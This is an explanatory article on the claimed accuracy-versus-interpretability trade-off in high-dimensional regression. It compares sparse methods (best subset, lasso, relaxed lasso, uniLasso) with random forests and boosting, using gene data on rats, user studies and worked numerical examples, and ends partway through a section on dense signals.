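# Whether sparse interpretable models must predict less accurately than black-box ensembles in high-dimensional regression

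## Regression with more predictors than observations, and the claimed trade-off

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other measurements, called predictors. In high-dimensional regression, the number of predictors, p, is much larger than the number of observations, n. Such problems are common in genetics, because one tissue sample yields readings on thousands of genes and samples are scarce.

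Sparse models and ensembles are competing approaches to these problems. A sparse model uses only a few of the available predictors, usually in one short equation that a person can read. An ensemble combines the predictions of many models, often hundreds. Nobody can read that many models as a whole, so people call the ensemble a black box. Ensembles have a reputation for accuracy, and many practitioners believe that choosing a readable equation means accepting worse predictions. Statisticians have argued about that belief since at least 2001.

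### Thirty rats and 200 genes

A good test case is a data set on 120 twelve-week-old male rats, described in *A Splicing Approach to Best Subset of Groups Selection* (2021). It records each rat's activity levels for TRIM32, a gene that can cause the inherited disorder Bardet-Biedl syndrome, and for 18,975 other genes. The task is to predict TRIM32's activity from that of the other genes.

Christidis, Van Aelst and Zamar (2022), in *Multi-Model Subset Selection*, narrowed 18,975 genes to 200 that earlier biological work had flagged as relevant, which made the problem easier. They fitted each method on 30 randomly chosen tissue samples (so p = 200 and n = 30), tested it on the other 90, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

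Ordinary least squares, the textbook method, chooses the coefficients that bring the equation closest to the observed outcomes. With 200 coefficients and 30 outcomes, infinitely many sets of coefficients match every outcome exactly, and most of them predict the next rat badly. Discarding the useless genes first is also difficult, because a useless gene can look useful in a small sample. If none of the 200 genes were related to TRIM32 and all varied independently, the strongest correlation with TRIM32 in a sample of 30 would still typically be about 0.5, which would look like a real association to someone who had measured only that gene.

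On the other hand, predicting TRIM32 may not require many genes. *A Splicing Approach to Best Subset of Groups Selection* also fits a smooth curve to a single gene, and the curve explains 71.2% of the variance in TRIM32. That figure somewhat overstates how well the curve predicts, because it comes from the same 120 rats used to choose the gene and fit the curve, but one gene still explains much of the variance.

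### Noise, and how to keep score

Regression models the outcome as y = f(x) + noise, where f(x) is the part that the predictors determine and the noise has variance σ². In the linear version, f(x) is a weighted sum, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ. According to Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the noise is usually the effect of variables that nobody measured.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of f(x) divided by σ². If f were known exactly, the predictors could explain 50% of the variance in the outcome at an SNR of 1, 75% at 3, and about 83% at 5.

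No method can predict the noise, so it makes sense to measure errors against it. Relative prediction error is the mean squared error on new data divided by σ². If a method's prediction is g(x), its expected squared error is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² plus σ². Divide by σ² and the score becomes

relative prediction error = 1 + (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / σ².

A method that knew f would score exactly 1, and nothing can do better. Now take the laziest method there is, which ignores the predictors and always predicts the mean. Its g(x) is a constant equal to the average of f(x), so the average of (f(x) − g(x))² is just the variance of f(x). The score is therefore 1 + SNR. (Estimating the mean from 30 samples, instead of knowing it, adds about a thirtieth to that.)

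Useful scores therefore fall between 1, the best possible, and 1 + SNR, the score for always predicting the mean. When the SNR is 1, a score of 1.7 means that the method has closed 30% of the gap between the two. A method that fits chance correlations can do worse than the mean and score above 1 + SNR.

Computing relative prediction error requires knowing the noise variance σ². The researcher sets σ² in a simulation, but nobody knows it for the rat data, and Christidis and colleagues report plain mean squared error there. A tie between two methods on real data can therefore mean either that both are close to the lowest achievable error or that both miss the same part of the signal.

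### Three kinds of model

A sparse linear model is a weighted sum of the predictors with most of the weights set to zero. For the rats, it might predict TRIM32 as 0.5 times gene A, minus 0.3 times gene B, plus 0.2 times gene C, and leave out the other 197 genes. Best subset selection chooses which genes to keep by searching for the combination of at most t predictors that fits best. The lasso instead penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero.

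A random forest, invented by Breiman, consists of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions ("is gene A above 2.1?") and predicts the average outcome of the training cases that gave the same answers. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the observations and bases each question on one of a few randomly selected predictors. For a numerical outcome, the forest's prediction is the average over the trees, 500 of them by default in the software that Christidis and colleagues used. Mentch and Hooker (2021) explain in *Bridging Breiman's Brook* that resampling aims to reduce the correlation between trees, because averaging does not correct mistakes that all the trees share.

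Gradient boosting also combines trees, but in sequence. The first tree makes a rough prediction, each later tree fits the error left by the trees before it, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. A later tree therefore cannot be interpreted without the earlier ones.

### Breiman's claim

Breiman described a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

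His evidence was mostly from classification, which means predicting a category. He compared a forest with a single tree on ten data sets, and the forest had the lower error on all ten. The error fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. All ten data sets had more observations than predictors, so this is not direct evidence about 200 genes and 30 rats. He also ran a forest on lymphoma data with 81 samples and 4,682 genes and reported a low error without first selecting genes, but he did not report how a short model would have done on those data.

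Breiman's hepatitis example uses 19 measurements on each of 155 patients to predict who survives. Always predicting survival is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) on all 19 measurements was wrong 17.4% of the time, and the forest 12.3%. The forest also identified two important measurements, each a near-substitute for the other. Breiman then ran logistic regression on one of them alone, and the error was 15.7%, lower than with all 19. This one-variable model misclassified about five more patients than the forest. When he instead kept the two variables that the logistic regression itself ranked highest, the error rose to 22.9%, worse than always predicting survival.

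A short model can predict better or worse than a long one of the same kind, depending on how its variables are chosen. The forest still predicted best, but it had also helped to find the good variable, which makes the 15.7% look a little better than it should. Even so, much of the simple model's poor accuracy came from how its variables were selected.

Breiman thought users could escape the dilemma by fitting an accurate model first and then examining it, because the goal is accurate information and a model need not be simple to provide it. Mentch and Hooker note that statisticians have absorbed much of his program, but they recommend against his favorite tool for examining models, which scrambles one predictor's values and measures how much the error rises. They report that it tends to inflate the importance of correlated predictors. This is a real problem for data like the rats', because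 genes that act together are correlated.

### Rudin's denial

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the trade-off a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), at least for structured data with meaningful columns. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried on a fixed version of the data differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could read the models, they were able to find and fix errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did.

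In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) responds to Breiman. She argues that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular data with noisy outcomes, because many models usually perform equally well on such data and some of them are likely to be simple. She exempts problems with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where huge neural networks perform best.

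Much of this dispute is about what counts as a simple model. Breiman's simple models were linear equations and trees built by his 1984 algorithm, which chooses one split at a time and never revises earlier splits. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card, including trees optimized as a whole and models that sum one curve per predictor. A short model with curves can predict well where a short linear model fails, and in that case Breiman and Rudin are each right about the models they call simple.

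Breiman's ten comparisons do not cover the case where p is much larger than n, and power-grid data are very different from data on 30 rats. Christidis, Van Aelst and Zamar (2026) address this case in *Objective-Driven Ensembles*. They agree with Breiman about single models, holding that sparse ones tend to predict less accurately than ensembles in this setting. The lasso tends to pick one gene arbitrarily from a correlated group, and any single model can pick up a correlation that exists only in the sample. But they do not think the loss of accuracy is mathematically necessary, and they propose using a handful of short equations instead of one.

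### What counts as interpretable

Rudin argues that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability, since what helps a judge may not help a geneticist. For a regression model, a reader can check whether it uses few predictors, whether it has few separate equations to look at, and whether a person can calculate a prediction by hand, for example from one rat's gene readings. A three-gene equation meets all three criteria, a forest of 500 trees meets none, and most of the interesting cases fall somewhere in between.

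People tend to assume that the third follows from the first two. Several teams have tested this on actual people.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough test, four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its output. The team chose apartments and coefficients so that the model's rounded prediction was the same in every version. Any difference in behavior therefore came from the presentation.

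As expected, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, worse even than people who saw none, although eight is within the range of seven plus or minus two items that Rudin cites as what a person can hold in mind at once.

On ordinary apartments, participants who could trace the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of the eight-feature black box. On average, they would have done better to copy the model.

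The experiments also included unusual apartments that the model priced badly. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though visible coefficients should make it easier to catch. The researchers suspected information overload. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because the difference between clear and black-box models essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. The difference was also absent in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before they saw any model.

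In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to run models by hand and to say how the prediction would change if an input changed. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations needed to run the model rose. A linear equation needs one multiplication and one addition per predictor, so it takes four operations with two predictors, 16 with eight, and 50 with 25.

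An equation's form, as well as its length, affects how easy it is to interpret. Logistic regression passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, so the same change in a predictor can move the output a lot or hardly at all. In a user study for *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), participants received the coefficients of either a logistic model or a linearized version of one. They were slightly better at judging the direction of a change with the linearized model, and far better at judging its size. Most said neither was easier to use, and one person chose logistic regression. Models that predict a number, like the ones for TRIM32, mostly avoid this difficulty.

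These findings may not fully carry over to genes, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested one kind of model in one domain, on laypeople. A geneticist may want a list of genes to take to the lab rather than a prediction she can compute in her head, and a list of 15 is fine for that. But the experiments do show that a model that is sparse in the statistician's sense can still be too long for people to trace. For the rats, Christidis and colleagues let each equation in their small ensembles use up to nine, 12 or 15 genes. Those limits are sparse against 200 candidates, but they all exceed the eight features that were already too many for people pricing apartments. A claim that a model is both accurate and interpretable should therefore state how many predictors it uses.

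### Where an ensemble's advantage could come from

If a forest predicts better than a lasso equation on some data set, there are three possible reasons. Whether a small model could have done as well depends on which one applies, and the result alone doesn't show that.

Averaging can lower estimation error. With 30 rats, the equation's genes and weights depend heavily on which rats were sampled. The average of many such equations is steadier than any one of them, as long as they do not all err in the same direction. Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals that cut logistic regressions from 15 variables to four. Combining many such models, fitted to resampled data, gave significantly more accurate predictions on test data than a single one. The average of several linear equations is itself a linear equation, so averaging need not make the model much harder to read, unless each equation brings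 in different genes and the list grows long.

An ensemble can also use many weak predictors. If 80 genes each have a small effect on TRIM32, a ten-gene equation ignores at least 70 of them. With 30 samples, best subset selection can include at most 29 predictors, whereas a forest of hundreds of trees will use nearly all the genes. This is the hardest advantage for a sparse model to match, because a sparse model leaves predictors out by definition. A single equation with small weights on all 200 genes would also collect these weak signals, but it would be about as hard to interpret as the forest.

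The last candidate is the ability to fit curves and interactions. A linear equation assumes that one more unit of gene A always adds the same amount. Trees don't assume this, and they can also let the effect of gene A depend on the level of gene B, which is an interaction. An ensemble built only from linear equations can fit neither curves nor interactions, so when one beats the lasso, there must be another reason. Small models can also include curves, and the one-gene curve for TRIM32 can be read from a single plot. Interactions are harder to find with any method, because 200 genes make 19,900 pairs and 30 rats are very few for telling a real interaction from one that appears by chance.

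## How a single sparse regression selects and shrinks predictors

Building a short equation requires choosing which predictors to include and how much weight to give each one. Searching for the best-looking predictors tends to select those that look good partly by luck, and least squares tends to exaggerate their weights. Many methods therefore shrink the weights toward zero. Methods for fitting one sparse equation differ mainly in how thoroughly they search and how much they shrink, and the best combination depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

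### Searching for the best subset

Let RSS stand for the residual sum of squares, which is the total squared gap between the observed outcomes and the equation's predictions for those same observations. Best subset selection solves

minimize ½ RSS, with at most t nonzero coefficients.

(The ½ doesn't change the answer, but it keeps later formulas tidy.)

Once the subset is fixed, least squares gives the weights immediately. The obvious algorithm fits every subset and keeps the one with the lowest RSS. With 15 predictors and at most 10 used, there are 30,826 subsets, few enough to fit them all easily. With the 200 genes in the rat data, there are about 22 quadrillion subsets of exactly ten genes, and a computer that fitted a million of them per second would need about 700 years. The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. For decades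 the standard software could handle only up to about 30 predictors.

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, got much further by combining a fast approximate method with a slow exact one. The fast method is projected gradient descent. It starts from some equation with t predictors and repeats the update

β ← keep the t largest entries of [β + (1/L) Xᵀ(y − Xβ)], and set the rest to zero.

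X is the table of predictor values, y is the list of outcomes, and Xᵀ(y − Xβ) measures how strongly each predictor is associated with what the current equation leaves unexplained. A predictor outside the equation enters when that association is strong enough to displace the weakest predictor inside. If the constant L is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, no step can increase the residual sum of squares. When the list of predictors stops changing, a final least-squares fit sets their weights.

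This procedure can get stuck on a list that no single step improves, even though a better list exists, so the team ran it from 50 random starting points. They then passed the best result to an integer optimization solver. The solver's version of the problem gives each predictor a switch zⱼ, equal to 0 or 1, and requires that

−M zⱼ ≤ βⱼ ≤ M zⱼ for every predictor, and z₁ + … + zₚ ≤ t,

where M is a number larger than any coefficient in the solution. A predictor whose switch is 0 has to have a coefficient of 0.

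If the switches could take fractional values such as 0.3, the problem would be easy to solve, and its minimum RSS would be a lower bound on the RSS of every real subset. The solver computes this bound, then splits the subsets into two groups by setting one switch to 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and computes a bound for each group. If a group's bound is higher than the RSS of a subset the solver has already found, the solver can discard the whole group without fitting any of its subsets.

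On simulated data with 30 observations and 2,000 predictors, the gradient steps alone ended with an RSS 16% to 132% higher than they reached within a few minutes when combined with the exact stage. Proving that an answer is optimal takes much longer than finding it. On diabetes data with 350 patients and 64 predictors, the solver found the best subsets of six and seven predictors within seconds, then needed 10 to 20 minutes to rule out anything better. When predictors far outnumbered observations, the proof took hours.

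*Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) presents a later algorithm that solves problems with n and p in the 100,000s. The algorithm also needed fewer observations than the lasso to recover all the true predictors, and it included almost no false ones. Exact search is therefore now feasible, although low RSS on the training data does not guarantee good predictions on new data.

### Penalties that shrink and select

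The lasso replaces the limit on the number of predictors with a charge for the size of the coefficients:

minimize ½ RSS + λ (|β₁| + … + |βₚ|).

The larger λ is, the fewer predictors have nonzero coefficients. To see why some coefficients are exactly zero, consider a standardized predictor that is uncorrelated with the others and has least-squares coefficient b. Moving its coefficient a tiny distance δ from zero toward b improves the fit term by about |b|δ and adds λδ to the penalty. If |b| is below λ, the penalty grows more than the fit improves, so the coefficient stays at zero. Otherwise, the coefficient moves toward b until it is λ short of it. This rule, called soft thresholding, subtracts λ from the size of every least-squares coefficient and sets to zero any that would change sign.

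Ridge regression penalizes squared coefficients, and the square of a tiny number is negligible. A small enough step away from zero in the right direction improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty, so ridge shrinks every coefficient and drops none.

The lasso's objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The usual algorithm, coordinate descent, cycles through the predictors one at a time until the coefficients stop changing. For each predictor, it computes the least-squares coefficient on whatever the other predictors leave unexplained, then applies soft thresholding.

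In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017), fitting the lasso at 100 values of λ took less than a hundredth of a second on a problem with 500 observations and 100 predictors. Subset selection, limited to three minutes per subset size, took about two hours on problems of the same size.

The elastic net adds a ridge penalty:

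minimize ½ RSS + λ₁ (|β₁| + … + |βₚ|) + ½ λ₂ (β₁² + … + βₚ²).

The elastic net's sum-of-squares term matters when predictors are near-copies of each other. Suppose two genes have identical readings and the equation needs a total weight of 2 on them. The lasso penalty is the same whether one gene gets 2 and the other 0, or each gets 1, so the choice is arbitrary. The sum of squares is 4 for the uneven split and 2 for the even one, so the elastic net splits the weight evenly. Coordinate descent also fits the elastic net, dividing each thresholded coefficient by 1 + λ₂ when the predictors are standardized. The drawback is a longer equation, because near-copies tend to enter together.

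The relaxed lasso uses the lasso to choose the predictors and then undoes some of the shrinkage. Nicolai Meinshausen proposed it in 2007, and Hastie and colleagues use a simplified version:

relaxed coefficients = γ × (lasso coefficients) + (1 − γ) × (least-squares coefficients on the predictors the lasso kept).

At γ = 1 this is the lasso, and at γ = 0 it is a plain least-squares fit on the predictors the lasso selects. λ and γ are chosen together using validation data held out from the fitting. The lasso fit accounts for nearly all the computation, so the method takes hardly any longer than the lasso alone.

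### Three coefficients and two possible truths

Suppose there are three uncorrelated predictors, all on the same scale, with least-squares coefficients of 3, 1.2 and 0.4. Subset selection with a threshold of 1 keeps the two coefficients above 1 unchanged, giving 3, 1.2 and 0. The lasso with λ = 1 subtracts 1 from each coefficient, stopping at zero, and gives 2, 0.2 and 0. The relaxed lasso with γ = ½ gives the average of the two, which is 2.5, 0.7 and 0.

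Which one is closest depends on the true coefficients. If only the first predictor matters, the true coefficients are (3, 0, 0), and the estimates 1.2 and 0.4 are noise. If all three matter and least squares happened to estimate them exactly, the true coefficients are (3, 1.2, 0.4). The table gives the sum of squared coefficient errors in each case. When the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, this sum equals the average of (f(x) − g(x))², the part of relative prediction error that a method can reduce.

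| Method | Coefficients | Error if the truth is (3, 0, 0) | Error if the truth is (3, 1.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3, 1.2, 0.4 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Best subset | 3, 1.2, 0 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Lasso | 2, 0.2, 0 | 1.04 | 2.16 |
| Relaxed lasso, γ = ½ | 2.5, 0.7, 0 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

When the coefficient of 1.2 is noise, subset selection keeps all of it, which adds a squared error of 1.2² = 1.44. The lasso removes most of the noise but also takes 1 off the real effect. When the 1.2 is real, the lasso takes 1 off both real effects. The relaxed lasso does best when the 1.2 is noise and is a tolerable compromise when it is real.

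The elastic net does worse than the lasso in both cases because the predictors here are uncorrelated, so the ridge penalty only adds shrinkage. With λ₂ = 0.25, its coefficients are 1.6, 0.16 and 0, and its errors are 1.99 and 3.20.

The threshold matters as much as the method. Subset selection limited to one predictor would have an error of 0 if the true coefficients were (3, 0, 0), and 1.60 if they were (3, 1.2, 0.4). In practice, researchers choose the threshold using cross-validation or a validation set, and both are noisy when n is 30.

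### The dispute over which one predicts best

Bertsimas and colleagues compared their subset selection solver with the lasso on simulated data whose true equation was sparse. One design had 50 observations and 1,000 predictors, with neighboring predictors correlated at 0.8 and five true predictors of equal weight. Subset selection predicted better and used far fewer predictors, because the lasso selected correlated neighbors along with the true predictors. Subset selection also predicted better with fewer predictors in a design with 50 observations, 2,000 independent predictors and six true coefficients ranging from −10 to 10.

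In two more designs, with 30 observations and 1,000 independent predictors, the methods predicted about equally well, though the lasso did slightly better at the lowest SNRs. Subset selection still used the fewest predictors.

Hastie and colleagues thought these simulations contained too little noise. The SNRs in the high-dimensional designs ran from about 3 to 10, so a perfect equation would explain 75% to 91% of the variance. In their experience, explaining half the variance is rare with noisy observational data, 20% is more typical, and 86% is "unheard of." They repeated the simulations at ten SNRs from 0.05 to 6, with four combinations of n and p, and gave each method a separate validation set for choosing its settings. They also included the relaxed lasso and forward stepwise selection, which starts with no predictors and at each step adds the one that most improves the fit.

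The lasso predicted more accurately than subset selection at low signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) and less accurately at high ones, but the crossover point varied widely. In the cases discussed in most detail, where neighboring predictors had a correlation of 0.35, it came at an SNR of about 1.22 with 100 observations and 10 predictors, and at about 0.42 with 500 observations and 100 predictors. With 1,000 predictors and only 50 or 100 observations, subset selection often failed to overtake the lasso at any SNR up to 6. At the lowest SNRs with 50 observations, every method did worse than predicting the mean, and subset selection did worst.

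The relaxed lasso matched or beat the other methods in nearly every configuration, and with 1,000 predictors its lead was clearest at high signal-to-noise ratios. It also selected about as few predictors as subset selection, except at low signal-to-noise ratios.

The claim that subset selection wins when the signal is strong holds up when there are plenty of observations. When predictors greatly outnumber observations, Hastie and colleagues disagree with Bertsimas and colleagues. Computing time could be part of the reason. Hastie and colleagues allowed the solver three minutes per subset size, while Bertsimas and colleagues allowed 66 minutes in their largest problems. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that their shorter limit may have hurt subset selection at high signal-to-noise ratios. With 1,000 predictors, their solver proved optimality for fewer than two of the 50 subset sizes on average.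 Bertsimas and colleagues also measured error at the same predictor values used for fitting, while Hastie and colleagues measured it at new ones.

Still, more computing time probably wouldn't make subset selection predict much better at low SNRs, because forward stepwise selection, which does no global search, predicted about as well throughout. Forward stepwise selection had looked bad in the earlier study because that study chose the method's settings with a formula instead of validation data.

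The search itself makes the fitted values follow the particular outcomes in the sample more closely, which statisticians measure in effective degrees of freedom. A least-squares equation with ten predictors chosen in advance has ten degrees of freedom. If the ten came from a search through 1,000 candidates, it can have far more, because some of those candidates are likely to match the noise by chance. The lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of predictors it selects, because its shrinkage offsets the effect of the search.

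*Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) gives an extreme case in which no predictor has any effect, but the method must still choose t of them. The best prediction is then always zero, and an equation is worse the further its predictions are from zero. Subset selection picks the t predictors whose fitted values are furthest from zero, because those reduce the RSS most, so it finds the worst of all the least-squares equations with t predictors.

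The rat data are at the favorable end of this range. Taken at face value, the single-gene curve that explained 71.2% of the variance in TRIM32 corresponds to an SNR of about 2.5, well above what Hastie and colleagues consider typical. But with 30 rats and 200 genes, this is the kind of problem where they found little reason to prefer subset selection to the lasso. They also point out that the methods differ much less in the share of variance explained than in relative error, which is a good argument for using whichever is easy to compute.

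### Shrinking a chosen subset

Mazumder, who had helped write the 2015 paper, now argued with his new co-authors that plain subset selection was never meant for very noisy data. Their fix keeps the limit on the number of predictors and adds a penalty:

minimize ½ RSS + λ (|β₁| + … + |βₚ|), with at most t nonzero coefficients.

(A second version penalizes the square root of the sum of squared coefficients instead.) The limit t now controls the length of the equation, and λ controls the shrinkage. The lasso tends to give long equations because its λ has to do both jobs. A λ large enough to remove the useless predictors also shrinks the useful ones too much, so the λ that predicts best on validation data is smaller and lets some useless predictors back in.

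With uncorrelated predictors, the solution keeps the t largest coefficients and subtracts λ from each. In the three-coefficient example, t = 2 and λ = ½ give 2.5, 0.7 and 0, the same values as the half-way relaxed lasso. When predictors are correlated, the two methods can differ because the relaxed lasso can only use predictors the lasso selects, while this method searches for its own set.

Mazumder and colleagues simulated data with seven true predictors, using either 50 observations and 100 predictors or 100 observations and 1,000 predictors. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1, plain subset selection predicted worse than both the lasso and ridge regression. Subset selection with shrinkage predicted about as well as the better of those two and used far fewer predictors than the lasso. As the SNR rose, the shrinkage mattered less and the method behaved more like plain subset selection.

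They also used real gene readings from 72 leukemia samples, narrowed to 2,000 genes. They simulated an outcome that depended on ten of those genes, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, and fitted the methods on about half the samples. Plain subset selection had its lowest error with three genes and overfitted from four onward. Subset selection with a lasso-type penalty had the lowest error of any method and used eight genes, while the lasso used about 30. Both versions of subset selection were sparse, so the gain in accuracy came from the shrinkage. A model with eight genes is also much easier for a geneticist to interpret than one with 30.

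These results somewhat favor sparse methods because the simulated outcomes depended on only seven or ten predictors. When many predictors each have a small effect, the accuracy of every sparse method is limited in a way that shrinkage can't fix. The comparison also left out the relaxed lasso because the paper by Hastie and colleagues appeared as the study was being finished.

### Letting each predictor's own effect guide the lasso

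Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, take a different route to short equations. Their method, uniLasso, works in three steps:

1. For each predictor, fit a line that predicts the outcome from that predictor alone. Then predict each observation's outcome from a line fitted to all the other observations.
2. Run a lasso that uses those predictions as its inputs and allows no negative weights.
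3. Multiply each weight by the slope of its one-predictor line to get the final coefficient.

A gene that is positively correlated with the outcome on its own can therefore never get a negative coefficient in the final equation. The second step also filters out weak predictors. If a predictor's correlation with the outcome is weaker than about √(2/n), its leave-one-out predictions correlate negatively with the outcome, and a lasso that doesn't allow negative weights usually drops it. The cutoff is about 0.08 for 300 observations and 0.26 for 30.

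With uncorrelated predictors, uniLasso subtracts approximately λ/|b| from a coefficient of size |b|, so it shrinks large coefficients less than small ones. The lasso subtracts λ regardless of size. In the three-coefficient example, λ = 1 gives uniLasso coefficients of roughly 2.67, 0.37 and 0. If the true coefficients are (3, 0, 0), the squared error is 0.25, lower than for any method in the table. If they are (3, 1.2, 0.4), it is 0.97, higher than for the relaxed lasso.

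The equations from uniLasso were much shorter than the lasso's. In simulations with 300 observations, 1,000 predictors and an SNR of about 1, uniLasso used 15 predictors on average and the lasso used 54. Their mean squared errors were 0.59 and 0.55, a difference about the size of the standard errors. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025) reports that, for heart disease, uniLasso's equation was over 50% sparser than the lasso's and their test errors differed by only 0.001.

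UniLasso can also do much worse than the lasso, as it did at high signal-to-noise ratios. Chatterjee and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the second predictor equals the first plus noise and the true coefficients are 1 and −0.5. The second predictor's negative effect doesn't appear when that predictor is fitted alone, so uniLasso can't use it properly, and uniLasso's error was about twice the lasso's. A user could detect a failure like this with cross-validation, because the estimated error would also be high.

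### Why the selected predictors keep changing

When predictors are correlated, the ones these methods select may not be the ones that affect the outcome. Suppose that genes A and B have a correlation of 0.95, only A affects the outcome, and the SNR is 1. In a sample of 30, B will show the stronger correlation with the outcome about one time in five, and a method that keeps only one of the two genes will then usually keep B.

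This mistake increases prediction error only slightly. The best equation based on B has a relative prediction error of 1.10, compared with 1 for the best equation based on A and 2 for always predicting the mean. But a geneticist using the selected predictor to decide which gene to study in the lab would study the wrong one.

With thousands of genes, many are near-substitutes for one another, and small changes in the data can change which ones are selected. Subset selection is especially unstable. Hastie and colleagues note that its fitted values jump when the outcomes cross a boundary at which one subset overtakes another, whereas the lasso's change continuously. But the lasso is unstable too. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that sparsity and algorithmic stability contradict each other, where an algorithm is stable if removing one training observation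 can change its predictions only slightly.

In *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017), Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess divided a large American housing survey into ten parts and ran a lasso on each to predict house values. The lasso used many variables in one part that it left out in another, yet its predictions were about equally accurate in all ten. Changing the lasso's settings can also change which variables it selects, even when the data stay the same. In *Machine Labor* (2022), a lasso chose control variables for a study of college and earnings, and both the number and the identity of the chosen variables changed with details of how the lasso was run.

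Chatterjee and colleagues give an even starker example, using readings on 559 proteins from 81 people, 61 of whom had cancer. The lasso selected 12 proteins and uniLasso selected nine, with only two in common. The lasso misclassified four of 30 test samples and uniLasso misclassified three. Someone who saw only the lasso's equation could not have known that a mostly different set of proteins predicted just as well.

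The signs of the coefficients can mislead too. One protein had a slightly negative slope on its own (−0.34) but a clearly positive coefficient in the lasso's equation (6.25). This isn't necessarily an error, since a coefficient describes what a predictor adds once the others are in the equation. But readers can't interpret the coefficient without knowing the other predictors, and its sign might have been different if the lasso had selected different ones.

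Some methods select features more consistently. In a test on 205 cars, Chatterjee and colleagues fitted price models on 50 random splits and, for every pair of models, divided the number of features in both by the number in at least one. The median was over 80% for uniLasso and 60% for the lasso, with similar test errors. This was an easy case, with more cars than features. The elastic net also makes selection more consistent by keeping correlated predictors together, but in the experiments of Mazumder and colleagues its equations had many more terms than the lasso's, which were already the longest among the sparse methods.

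Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, tackles the problem directly. It runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps only the predictors that come up in a large fraction of the runs. If each run selects q predictors on average and the required fraction is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) p).

With 200 genes, ten selected per run and a required fraction of 90%, the limit is about 0.6 false genes. The guarantee assumes that every useless predictor is equally likely to be selected by mistake. This is doubtful for genes, because a useless gene that is correlated with a useful one gets selected more often.

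Nearly interchangeable predictors cause trouble here as well. If five nearly identical genes carry the same signal and the lasso picks one at random each time, each gene is selected in about a fifth of the runs. None reaches 90%, so the final list leaves out all five, even though almost every run needed one of them to predict well.

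## When many predictors each matter a little

Methods that fit one short equation work best when a few predictors carry most of the signal. Statisticians call the true relationship sparse in that case, and dense when many predictors each have a small effect. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) describes an in-between case, approximate sparsity, where most predictors have a little explanatory power and only a few have much.

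When the outcome depends on many predictors, a sparse linear equation can predict less accurately than a dense one, even if the true relationship has no curves or interactions. Suppose 100 independent predictors, each with variance 1, all have a true coefficient of 0.1. Each adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance of the signal, which totals 1. If the noise variance is also 1, always predicting the mean has a relative prediction error of 2. An equation that uses any ten of the predictors with exactly the right weights captures a tenth of the signal variance, which reduces the error only to 1.9.

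Ridge regression keeps all 100 predictors. Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, give a formula for ridge's error with independent predictors. At an SNR of 1 and with the best penalty, it simplifies to

relative prediction error = 1 + (√(1 + 4c²) − 1) / (2c), where c = p/n.

Ridge scores about 1.19 with 500 observations and about 1.78 with only 50. Even with 50, it does better than the ten-predictor equation, although that equation had perfect weights and ridge had to estimate all 100 of its weights.

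### The price of finding the right predictors

If someone named the s active predictors in advance, least squares would only have to estimate their weights, and with plenty of observations its error above the noise would be about σ²s/n. Searching for them costs more, because some subsets match the noise by chance, and the logarithm of the number of possible subsets grows roughly like s log(p/s). The standard error rate for sparse regression is therefore

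error above the noise ≈ C × σ² × s log(p/s) / n,

where the logarithm is natural and C is a constant that depends on the method and on the correlations among the predictors.

With n = 50, p = 500 and five active predictors, the rate is 5 × log(100) / 50, or about 0.46. It rises to 100 × log(5) / 50, or about 3.2, with 100 active predictors.

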